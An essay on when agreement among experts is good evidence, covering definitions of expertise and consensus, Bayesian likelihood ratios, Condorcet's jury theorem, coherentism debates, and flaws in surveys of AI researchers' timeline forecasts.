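# When Expert Consensus Counts as Evidence

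## Consensus, experts and evidence

An expert consensus is agreement on a claim by a large majority of the people most competent to judge it. Courts and governments treat such agreement as a reason to believe the claim, and so does nearly everyone who takes a medicine without reading the trials. They are usually right to do so, but experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth, and an outsider who sees only the agreement may not be able to tell. This is hardest to tell when nobody can yet check the claim against events, as with many forecasts about advanced AI.

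Most people rightly trust scientists' agreement that humans are warming the climate. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed geoscientists for *Consensus revisited*. Of the 153 whose climate expertise they had independently confirmed, 98.7% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. The National Academies (2025) reached the same conclusion from several lines of evidence and found no known natural driver that could explain the warming.

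Soviet biologists' public agreement with Trofim Lysenko deserved no such trust. Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, promoted a doctrine that rejected the existence of genes. At a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in August 1948, he announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. In *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) count eight defenders of genetics among the 56 speakers at the meeting, and report that all but one of the eight recanted. A survey of public statements that autumn might well have found agreement about as complete as that among climate scientists.

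### Who counts as an expert

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. Grundmann, in *Experts*, defines experts as the top performers in their domain, thanks to talent and rigorous training. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, sorts the definitions by what people want experts for. Some philosophers hold that an expert must be able to give laypeople information they lack, but Croce prefers to require the ability to advance the discipline.

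Goldman's requirement of true belief makes it hard to use experts as evidence, because a layperson would have to know which beliefs in the field are true before knowing who the experts are. A field in deep dispute might also turn out to have very few experts, since the two sides cannot both be right. It is safer to define an expert as someone whose training and work make them markedly more competent than most people at judging claims in a domain. This definition leaves experts' reliability, or how often they are right about a given kind of question, to be investigated rather than assumed. It also fits how outsiders identify experts. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén commits to no particular account of expertise but assumes that laypeople can recognise scientific experts fairly easily from their qualifications, affiliations and research output.

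The measured level of agreement can depend on who counts as an expert. Myers and colleagues defined experts in several ways and found that agreement on human-caused warming ranged from 91% to 100%, generally rising with expertise. It was 100% among confirmed experts who had each published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019. The choice of definition therefore hardly matters in climate science, but it could matter a good deal in other fields. The narrowest definition may not be the best one there, since people who doubt that a subject is worth studying may never publish on it.

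A layperson is someone who cannot assess the technical evidence for a claim and must judge it partly by what experts say. Whether someone is a layperson depends on the claim, not on their general education, so even a distinguished geneticist is a layperson about ice sheets.

### What counts as a consensus

A consensus is agreement on a claim by a large majority of the relevant experts, while unanimity is agreement by virtually all of them. Dellsén draws this distinction, but other writers do not always follow it. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, uses "consensus" for what Dellsén calls unanimity. Tucker expects complete agreement within the community of experts, though not among all human beings, since some people still deny that the Earth is round. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, rejects this requirement. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS,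 yet the claim guides research and treatment, and universities teach it as fact. Miller thinks it would be odd to say that no consensus exists there, and doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has been complete.

Tucker seems to have a looser standard in his book *Our Knowledge of the Past*. In the passages that Godfrey (2025) quotes in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, dissent is acceptable as long as those who agree are a varied group and the dissenters are alike enough for a shared bias to explain their view. Readers of this literature should still check which of the two things a writer means by "consensus", particularly because Dellsén argues that a little dissent can make an agreement better evidence.

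Different methods of finding out whether a consensus exists measure different things. Myers and colleagues asked people, while other researchers count papers. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* reports on a random sample of 3,000 climate-related papers, drawn from 88,125 published since 2012. The 97% figure often cited in discussions of climate change comes partly from a similar count, in which 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed the view that humans are causing warming. Dellsén moves from those abstracts to "97% of climate scientists" without comment, but the two numbers could differ, because a tally of papers counts a prolific author many times and leaves out abstracts that take no position.

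Miller's survey of the field, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes an algorithm by Shwed and Bearman that tries to detect consensus automatically by looking for clusters in citation networks. The method is based on the assumption that a scientist who cites a paper probably agrees with it. Critics separated approving citations from disapproving ones and got different clusters. Somebody has to read the papers to separate the citations, so much of the advantage of automation may disappear.

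A negotiated compromise differs from a consensus, though committees often call it one. A committee that must issue a joint statement looks for wording that every member can sign, and vague wording is easier to sign. Members may sign without having changed their minds, because they accept the procedure or do not object strongly enough to hold things up. The signatures alone establish only that each member found the text tolerable, but a joint statement can still be good evidence if the members' separate judgements already overlapped on what it contains.

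A group may publicly accept a position that some of its members privately doubt. This need not involve dishonesty. In the eighteenth century, chemists and physicists explained heat by an invisible fluid called caloric. Some believed in the fluid and others treated it as a useful device, but all reasoned with it. Miller considers such cases normal in science and adopts the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief. On that account, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to letting it stand as the group's position, whether or not they individually believe it. In a later book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Miller adds that most philosophers of science care less about a scientist's personal beliefs than about what the scientist publicly accepts for the sake of research.

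That may be the right way to describe how a community does research. But it is risky for a layperson who wants to infer something from the agreement, because people can publicly accept a position for reasons unrelated to its truth. Miller's own example, which he takes from John Beatty, is a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation that leading geneticists drafted for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956. The report masked their major disagreements about what level of radiation was safe. They worried that physicists would claim the question for themselves if geneticists did not present a united front, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. A starker case is that of Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He publicly declared Lysenko's ideas correct in August 1948, and Borinskaya and colleagues quote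 his diary: "Everything is so sad and shameful."

Miller calls agreements like these "non-cognitive" and gives a reason for discounting them, which is that people would probably have reached them whether or not the view was true. The same reason applies much more widely.

### When agreement is evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A wet pavement is evidence of rain because pavements are wet more often when it has rained. If a street-cleaning lorry wets the pavement every morning whether or not it has rained, a wet pavement is then no evidence of rain. The same test applies to agreement among experts.

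Bayes' rule turns the test into arithmetic. Write T for the claim and C for the observation that experts agree on it. In its odds form the rule is:

P(T | C) / P(not-T | C) = (P(T) / P(not-T)) × (P(C | T) / P(C | not-T))

The left-hand side is the odds that the claim is true, given the agreement. The first factor on the right is the odds before anyone learned of the agreement. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agreement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

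Suppose a layperson gives a claim odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and experts in the field would come to agree on such a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so if the experts agree, the odds become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, and the probability rises to about 67%. Now suppose the layperson is in Moscow in 1948, with the same starting odds, and biologists there would publicly endorse a party-approved claim 95% of the time, whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so their agreement is not evidence for the claim and the probability stays at 25%, even though agreement was much more likely than in the first case.

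Nobody has exact figures for these probabilities. The rule is useful mainly because it draws attention to the one people tend to forget, the probability that the experts would have agreed anyway. Tucker's account is in effect a way of estimating it. He treats each consensus as a historical event with competing explanations, including shared knowledge, coercion and common bias. The consensus is a fallible indicator of knowledge when shared knowledge explains it better than any rival explanation.

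Tucker compares knowledge with its rivals, whereas Bayes' rule as written above compares truth with falsehood. A belief can be true without being knowledge, as when someone happens to read the right time off a broken watch. Similarly, a government could in principle coerce its scientists into agreeing on something true, and their agreement would still give an outsider no reason to believe it.

### Two traditions, and a proposal to drop the word

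People have long disputed whether agreement is a sign of knowledge. Miller traces one tradition back to the Roman physician Galen, who held that philosophers lack knowledge because they quibble and, unlike mathematicians, cannot agree. Kant similarly complained that metaphysics had not matured into a proper science because metaphysicians could not reach consensus. More recent defenders of consensus, including Elizabeth Anderson, start from the layperson's position. They grant that biases and interests affect scientific controversies, but hold that science is still the most reliable route to the truth, so someone who cannot assess the evidence has nothing better to go on than what scientists agree about.

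Galen and Kant, though, infer a lack of knowledge from a lack of agreement, and inferring knowledge from agreement needs an extra premise. If knowledge tends to produce agreement, then persistent disagreement is evidence that knowledge is missing, but agreement is evidence of knowledge only if people seldom agree without it.

Writers in the opposed tradition doubt this, or think that agreement does harm even when it is correct. John Stuart Mill argued that people need dissent to correct their views when they are wrong and to justify them when they are right. Paul Feyerabend held that science advances only through a constant stream of rival theories. Nicholas Rescher argued against associating consensus with truth or the end of inquiry. They can also cite past expert errors. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who defends the consensus on climate change, notes that doctors once prescribed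 arsenic for stomach ailments and that geophysicists were confident that continents could not drift.

Much of this is advice to researchers, not onlookers. Even if Feyerabend is right that a field needs rival theories, a layperson could still be right to believe what the field currently agrees on. But Mill's argument also applies to onlookers. When nobody is free to object to a claim, objections that might have refuted it are never raised, and people would probably go on agreeing on it even if it were false. In Bayesian terms, suppressing dissent raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The two traditions conflict less than they seem to, because a defender of consensus can accept Mill's point as a condition for trusting an agreement.

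In April 2025 Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, proposed that policymakers replace the phrase "scientific consensus" with "convergence of evidence". According to Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, Thorp objects that the public takes a consensus to be something like an opinion poll result, while scientists mean that independent lines of inquiry have led to the same conclusion. Opponents can then discredit an appeal to consensus merely by finding some scientists who disagree. The Conversation's *Appeals to the climate consensus can give the wrong impression* includes an example of the evidence Thorp wants people to hear about. The stratosphere has been cooling while the lower atmosphere and the oceans warm, which is the pattern expected from greenhouse gases and not from changes in the sun. 4gravitons' *There Is No Shortcut to Saying What You Mean* (2025) adds another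 reason for the change, which is that conclusions based on evidence survive even if somebody silences the scientists, just as the evidence for genes was still as good after the Moscow meeting.

Hawks doubts that a new phrase will help. Researchers in one field often have the same teachers, funders and reviewers, and they tend to frame their questions and choose their tests in similar ways, so their lines of evidence may be less independent than they look. Thorp's phrase better describes what scientists ought to have when they agree, but laypeople who cannot assess the evidence cannot assess whether it converges either. They have to take the experts' word for it, so they still have to decide whether to trust the experts' agreement.

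Two groups of conditions affect whether expert consensus counts as evidence. The conditions about content are whether the experts agree on a single claim, how specific that claim is, and whether it falls within their expertise. The conditions about causal process are whether the experts judged independently and whether they agree because the claim is true.

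## Why agreement among independent, reliable experts supports a claim

The simplest argument for trusting a consensus has two premises. The first is that each expert is more likely to endorse the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second is that the experts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one expert's opinion does not help predict another's. When both premises hold, each additional endorsement makes the claim more probable, and a few mediocre experts can together provide strong evidence.

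The argument treats an expert much like a thermometer, which people can use without knowing how it works. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, distinguishes this approach from economists' models in which experts may distort what they say to influence a decision. In this approach, the layperson assumes that experts say what they think and considers only how accurate their opinions are.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

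Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and each expert gets it right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. An expert then endorses a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4, so a single endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This is weak evidence, which would raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%.

If two such experts are independent, they both endorse a true claim with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.4. The ratio for the pair is 2.25, which is 1.5 × 1.5. The same holds for any number of independent experts. Writing E1 to En for their opinions and LR for the likelihood ratio of each:

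P(E1, ..., En | T) / P(E1, ..., En | not-T) = LR1 × LR2 × ... × LRn

If independent experts each judge correctly 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten endorsements have a combined ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. A rejection has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, which cancels one endorsement. If eight experts endorse the claim and two reject it, the ratio is therefore 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11 to 1. Only the margin matters on these assumptions, so a split of 60 to 50 among 110 experts supports the claim as strongly as unanimous agreement among ten.

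The result still depends on the starting odds. Someone who started at 1 to 99 should end at 58 to 99, a probability of about 37%, which is high enough to take the claim seriously but too low to believe it.

The 60% figure also depends on the unstated assumption that experts are as good at rejecting false claims as at endorsing true ones. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease in 90% of the patients who have it and in 80% of those who don't. Each diagnosis has a ratio of only 1.125, and ten doctors who agree reach about 3 to 1. Although these doctors rarely miss a case, their agreement is weak evidence because each of them would probably also diagnose the disease in a patient who doesn't have it.

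Reliable experts' opinions should be correlated even when the experts are independent. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) imagines that Helen says a robbery suspect has a gun and Peter says the suspect is a professional criminal. Even if they have never met, Peter's statement makes Helen's more likely, since Peter may well be right and criminals often have guns. With the 60% experts and even starting odds, one endorsement raises the chance of a second from 50% to 52%. Independence excludes any link that remains once the facts are fixed, such as both experts having relied on the same faulty study.

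### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known result of this kind in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents a modern form, in which a group decides between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

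O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, gives the formula. For n members, where M is the smallest number that makes a majority and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n:

P(majority correct) = sum from k = M to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

When people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78.4% of the time, and the majority in a group of nine is right 90.1% of the time. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

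That 98% is an average over all the ways the vote could go, and it can mislead someone who knows the actual count. If the 101 voters split 51 to 50, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so at even starting odds the majority has only a 60% chance of being right, the same as one voter. The average is so high because most votes have wider margins.

The result reverses when members are right less than half the time. By O'Leary's figures, if each member is right 30% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% of the time in a group of three and 9.9% in a group of nine. A majority of 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time would be right about 2% of the time. At 40% accuracy, each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of two thirds, so ten endorsements are evidence of about 58 to 1 *against* the claim.

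Experts who are right about most questions can still do worse than a coin on questions of a particular kind, such as trials in which honest-seeming witnesses are lying. Suppose that half the questions in a field are straightforward, and experts get 90% of those right, while the other half are misleading, and they get 30% of those right. Each expert's overall accuracy is 60%. But a majority of 101 experts would get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it would be right about half the time, slightly less often than a single expert. The theorem fails here because the misleading evidence affects everyone at once. For much the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible. A layperson needs to know how reliable experts are on the kind of question at hand, and a field's general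 record may be a poor guide to that.

Some evidence suggests that pooling expert judgements works in practice. O'Leary reports that individual experts in some domains have been right between 45% and 85% of the time, and that a 1976 study by Libby found that the consensus judgement was correct more often than 42 of 43 individuals. Researchers could measure this accuracy only because they could check the answers. Miller notes that some philosophers cite Condorcet as a reason to defer to a scientific consensus, but that it is unclear which real cases meet Condorcet's assumptions, or how anyone could tell.

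O'Leary also advises against relying on a consensus when the members' accuracy and the claim's starting probability add up to less than 1. If the experts are each right 60% of the time, a layperson following this rule would ignore their consensus on any claim with a starting probability below 40%. This seems to be a mistake, at least for people who want to know what to believe. The rule adjusts each member's accuracy for the low starting probability, so it counts that probability once per member. Bayes' rule counts it only once, and under it, agreement among ten independent experts with 60% accuracy would raise a claim's probability from 10% to over 86%.

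### Agreement on one answer out of many

On a yes-or-no question, any two people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. Many questions have far more than two possible answers, and people who get those wrong will usually disagree with one another, so agreement on such questions is stronger evidence that the shared answer is right.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946. He imagined relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story, and he thought their agreement could establish the story even if it was improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a passage in which he compares false witnesses agreeing by chance to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a very large lot. Lewis was mainly interested in whether memories that fit together can support one another when any of them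 might be mistaken.

Suppose a question has m possible answers, all equally likely at the start. Two independent witnesses each name the right answer with probability r, and when they are wrong, they are equally likely to name any of the m − 1 wrong answers. Both witnesses name answer A.

- If A is right, they both name it with probability r².
- If some other answer is right, each names A with probability (1 − r)/(m − 1), and both do so with the square of that.
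- The starting odds on A are 1 to m − 1.

Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds in favour of A:

r²(m − 1) / (1 − r)²

| Possible answers (m) | Accuracy (r) | Odds on A after one report | Odds on A after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | about 12 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |

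When a question has two possible answers, witnesses who are right half the time are guessing, so their agreement is worthless as evidence. If there are 1,000 possible answers, agreement between two witnesses with the same accuracy leaves almost no doubt. Even if each is wrong 90% of the time, an answer they agree on is about 92% likely to be right, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely choose the same wrong answer. If a third such witness also chose it, the odds that it is right would rise to about 1,369 to 1.

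A specific answer starts at odds of only 1 to m − 1. But each report in its favor has a likelihood ratio of r(m − 1)/(1 − r), which grows in proportion to m − 1. The first report's factor of m − 1 cancels the low starting odds, and each later report raises the odds by a larger factor when m is larger.

Agreement among independent witnesses can make people more confident of a strange story than of an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. If two witnesses who are each right 20% of the time name the same one of ten answers, that answer is about 36% likely to be right. If they name the same one of 1,000, it is about 98% likely to be right, although it was a hundred times less probable before they answered.

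The comparison keeps accuracy fixed, but people are usually less accurate when there are more ways to go wrong. Agreement can still support an answer even when accuracy is low. On a question with 1,000 possible answers, two witnesses each need to be right only a little over 3% of the time for the answer they agree on to be more likely right than wrong.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

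Lewis insisted that each witness must have some credibility alone, however slight. In 1985, Laurence BonJour argued that this is unnecessary because, if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. BonJour was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together rather than by resting on a foundation of beliefs that are already justified. If agreement could make good evidence out of reports that have no credibility alone, coherence might likewise justify a whole system of beliefs.

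Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that if independent reports are individually worthless as evidence, they are also worthless when combined. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) sets out the proof. If hearing a witness assert A leaves the probability of A unchanged, then the witness is exactly as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of any number of these ratios is also 1. The last row of the table is an example, since those witnesses pick one of 1,000 answers at random. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who say different things that support each other, like Helen and Peter.

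Part of the disagreement may be about wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim 50% likely. On that reading BonJour is right, as the second row of the table shows. One report raises the probability of A from 0.1% to 50%, and a second raises it to 99.9%. But Lewis could have accepted this too, because the first report already made A more likely.

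Huemer has since withdrawn his objection, though he still finds coherentism implausible. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that he had required independence to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker condition is enough. Once one witness has asserted A, the other need only be more likely to concur if A is true than if it is false. He also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged *when the other witness does not back it up*. Under these conditions, agreement can raise the probability of A, but the witnesses are no longer worthless in Lewis's sense. Someone who has heard only one must allow for the chance that the other would concur, and so should already think A slightly more probable.

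Poston defends BonJour differently, by replacing probability theory with a model that scores hypotheses on how well they explain the evidence. Given one report from an unknown witness, the hypotheses that the witness is truthful and misleading score equally. When several such witnesses give matching reports, the hypothesis that they are truthful scores higher. This plausibly describes how people reason about strangers, but knowing nothing about a witness is different from knowing that the witness is useless. If the stars have no bearing on health, a hundred astrologers who agree on a diagnosis provide no more evidence for it than one does.

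In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, Duddy (2013) finds a more useful exception: the proofs do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Two witnesses who name the same robber may be repeating a guess, but if both also mention his odd socks, they probably saw him.

Lewis seems to have thought that with enough agreement, we need not know how credible each report is, provided each has some credibility. Olsson rejects this, and the table supports him. With 1,000 possible answers, the same agreement favors the claim by 999 to 1 when it comes from one pair of witnesses and by 12 to 1 when it comes from another. In 2003, Bovens and Hartmann proved more generally that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, other things being equal, even if the reports are independent and each has some credibility. Which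 set is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. So a layperson cannot tell how probable a claim is just from how much the experts agree, and needs at least a rough idea of their reliability.

### When wrong answers cluster

Lewis described a false witness as choosing among "equally possible" stories, and the formula relies on the same assumption. But people's mistakes are seldom equally likely. When they estimate a quantity, they tend to pick round numbers, and when they guess who committed a crime, they may pick someone who has been in the newspapers.

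Agreement on a specific answer can lose its advantage as evidence when errors cluster. In the earlier example, witnesses are right half the time on a question with 1,000 answers. If half of those who are wrong settle on one popular answer, a witness names it with probability 0.5 when that answer is right and 0.25 when it is wrong. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, instead of the 999 it would have if errors were evenly spread. Two reports raise the odds of the popular answer from 1 to 999 to 4 to 999, or about 0.4%, instead of the 99.9% given by the original formula. If witnesses were right only 10% of the time, their agreement on the popular answer would be evidence against it, because they would name it 45% of the time when it was wrong and only 10% of the time when it was right.

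Independent people can still agree by guessing. Two people who have never met or read the same book can both round a guess to 100. It therefore helps to ask what an expert with no real knowledge of the matter would have said. Ten experts who separately estimate a quantity at 1,000 may all know little about it, but it is hard to see how all ten could have guessed 1,370.

### Claims that almost any outcome would satisfy

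Agreement on a vague claim is also weaker evidence, because experts can endorse such a claim almost regardless of their detailed views. Olsson compares two witnesses who both say that Steve committed a robbery with two who both say that Steve, Martin or David did. Both pairs agree completely, but the agreement on Steve alone is more striking.

Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Coherence and the Role of Specificity*, use a map of Tokyo divided into 100 numbered squares. In one case, one respondent points to squares 21 to 30 and another to squares 30 to 39, so they overlap on a single square. In the other case, the respondents point to squares 3 to 82 and 19 to 98, so they overlap on 64, but any two sets of 80 squares out of 100 must share at least 60. Bovens and Hartmann decline to call either pair more coherent, because the larger overlap was expected and the smaller one is surprising.

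In the witness model, expert agreement can add very little support to a vague claim. Suppose experts are right 10% of the time on a question with 1,000 possible answers, and a claim is vague enough that 900 of those answers would satisfy it. An expert endorses the claim whenever their own answer is among the 900. That happens about 91% of the time if the claim is true and 81% of the time if it is false, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12. Two endorsements raise the claim's probability only from 90% to about 92%, whereas two of the same experts naming the same single answer raise that answer's probability from 0.1% to about 92%.

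Experts may also have a motive for being vague. Valsecchi describes a model by Crawford and Sobel in which an expert knows the exact truth but wants a decision-maker to act on it differently than the decision-maker would prefer. In equilibrium, the expert reveals only a range that contains the truth, and tends to be less precise the more their interests diverge. Whatever the reason experts are vague, a layperson will usually learn more by asking each one separately for a specific answer and comparing the answers than by asking whether they all accept a general statement.

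## Whether the experts agree on one and the same claim

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the experts all endorse the same claim. If two experts endorse claims that sound alike but differ slightly, each claim has only one endorsement. Agreement also supports only what the experts accepted, which may not be what the person quoting them wants to show. A layperson should therefore check that the experts endorse the same claim, and that it is the one they are cited to support.

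### Ways to agree on less than it seems

In 1951 a board of American intelligence officials agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials, then asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had agreed on a phrase, but some thought an attack unlikely and others thought it likely, so they agreed only that the chance was between about 20% and 80%.

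Experts can also reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Suppose a house is unsafe if the ground beneath it is sinking or swelling, and safe otherwise. Two surveyors call it unsafe, but one blames sinking and the other blames swelling. At least one of them is wrong about the ground, and could be right about the house only by luck.

Their agreement is still some evidence. Suppose that sinking and swelling are equally likely at the start, that each surveyor independently picks the right one of the three diagnoses 60% of the time, and that mistakes are split evenly between the other two. One verdict of "unsafe" then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and two verdicts have a ratio of 4. The ratio rises to 5 if the surveyors agree on the cause and falls to 3 if they disagree, which is still stronger evidence than one surveyor's opinion. Different reasons weaken the evidence only when they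 exclude each other. Some climate scientists study the cooling stratosphere and others the warming oceans, but both kinds of evidence can be sound.

A median can look like a shared opinion even when nobody holds it. If five doctors put the chance that a lump is cancerous at 5% and five put it at 95%, the median is 50%. A patient who heard only that figure would think the doctors were undecided, when each is nearly sure and the two groups contradict each other. The patient would probably do best to find out why the two groups disagree.

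The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found a real split of this kind in a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts. It asked how widely the ability to develop the most advanced AI will have spread by 2035. Of the experts, 46% expect a few actors to keep it to themselves, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. An average of their answers would describe a moderate spread, which few of them predicted. CFR suggests that one camp expects progress to keep requiring more and more data and computing power, and that the other expects breakthroughs to make advanced AI cheap.

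People often cite agreement on a weak claim in support of a strong one. Nearly all the climate experts whom Myers and colleagues surveyed accepted that human activity has caused most of the recent warming. An expert can accept that without taking a view on how severe the warming will be, so the survey result does not show agreement that it will be catastrophic.

The strong claim does gain a little from such agreement. Catastrophic human-caused warming requires human-caused warming, so ruling out the possibility that humans are not responsible makes the catastrophe somewhat more probable. If a strong claim S implies a weak claim W, then:

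P(S | W) = P(S) / P(W)

Someone who thought W was 80% likely and S was 20% likely, and who then became certain of W, should raise the probability of S to 25%. Further agreement on W cannot raise it above that.

### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers are a good test of the condition because the people who run them publish their questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports on a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part, about 15% of those it contacted. It paid respondents, and its invitation did not mention risk.

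AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and concern what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

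Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% in 2047, and the one for full automation reaches 50% in 2116.

The gap is hard to make sense of. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. AI Impacts also found gaps of more than 60 years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

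The gap is unlikely to be due to a difference between the two groups of people. Assignment was random, the groups were large, with 1,714 answers to one question and 774 to the other, and the gap has appeared three times.

The instructions also differed. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. The forecasts are already ten years apart at 10% probability (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations), and presumably few respondents expected a major disaster so soon.

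The questions leading up to the one about occupations seem a more promising explanation. Respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. By the time they reached full automation, they had a hard case in mind, whereas someone who reads "every task" may picture ordinary tasks and overlook the difficult ones. This would explain the direction of the gap and why it recurs in surveys with nearly identical questions. AI Impacts could test this by asking about full automation without the earlier questions.

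Researchers may also think that an occupation includes something beyond its tasks, so that a list of everything a surgeon does would not fully describe a surgeon's job. If so, the two questions concern different events, and both forecasts could be sincere. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

A third estimate comes from asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 for full automation. This may be only weak support for the earlier date, because respondents probably don't think of the hardest occupations when asked about one research area either, so the estimate could share whatever fault the question about tasks has.

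The wording of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. AI Impacts gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. The first group's forecasts put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

People can cite this survey to say that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people by the middle of the century, or that they expect it in the next century, so it would be a mistake to call either date the consensus. The 2047 date comes from averaging curves that Grace and colleagues describe as widely spread, so it isn't the date a typical respondent gave. They warn that the average had a narrower margin of error in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because the respondents agreed more.

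### Forecasts of what a panel will say

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public questions about AI. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on its early results, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's medians can therefore hide wide disagreement. The median expert predicted that drugs discovered by AI would account for 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, but a quarter of the experts predicted 50% or more and another quarter predicted 10% or less.

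One LEAP question described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched actual progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would come about.

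*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out the mistake. A forecast of how many people will choose something is different from the probability that it will happen, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 45% of the vote is different from a 45% chance of victory. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and 77% the moderate one. Another expects the whole panel to agree by 2030, and thinks there is a 23% chance that it will agree on the rapid scenario. Both should answer 23%, although the first panellist sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

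The original wording had a smaller error too. A scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true in full, so even a real probability of 23% would not have been the probability that everything in the description happens. The institute corrected its wording, and now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel a question about AGI that has a similar form. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

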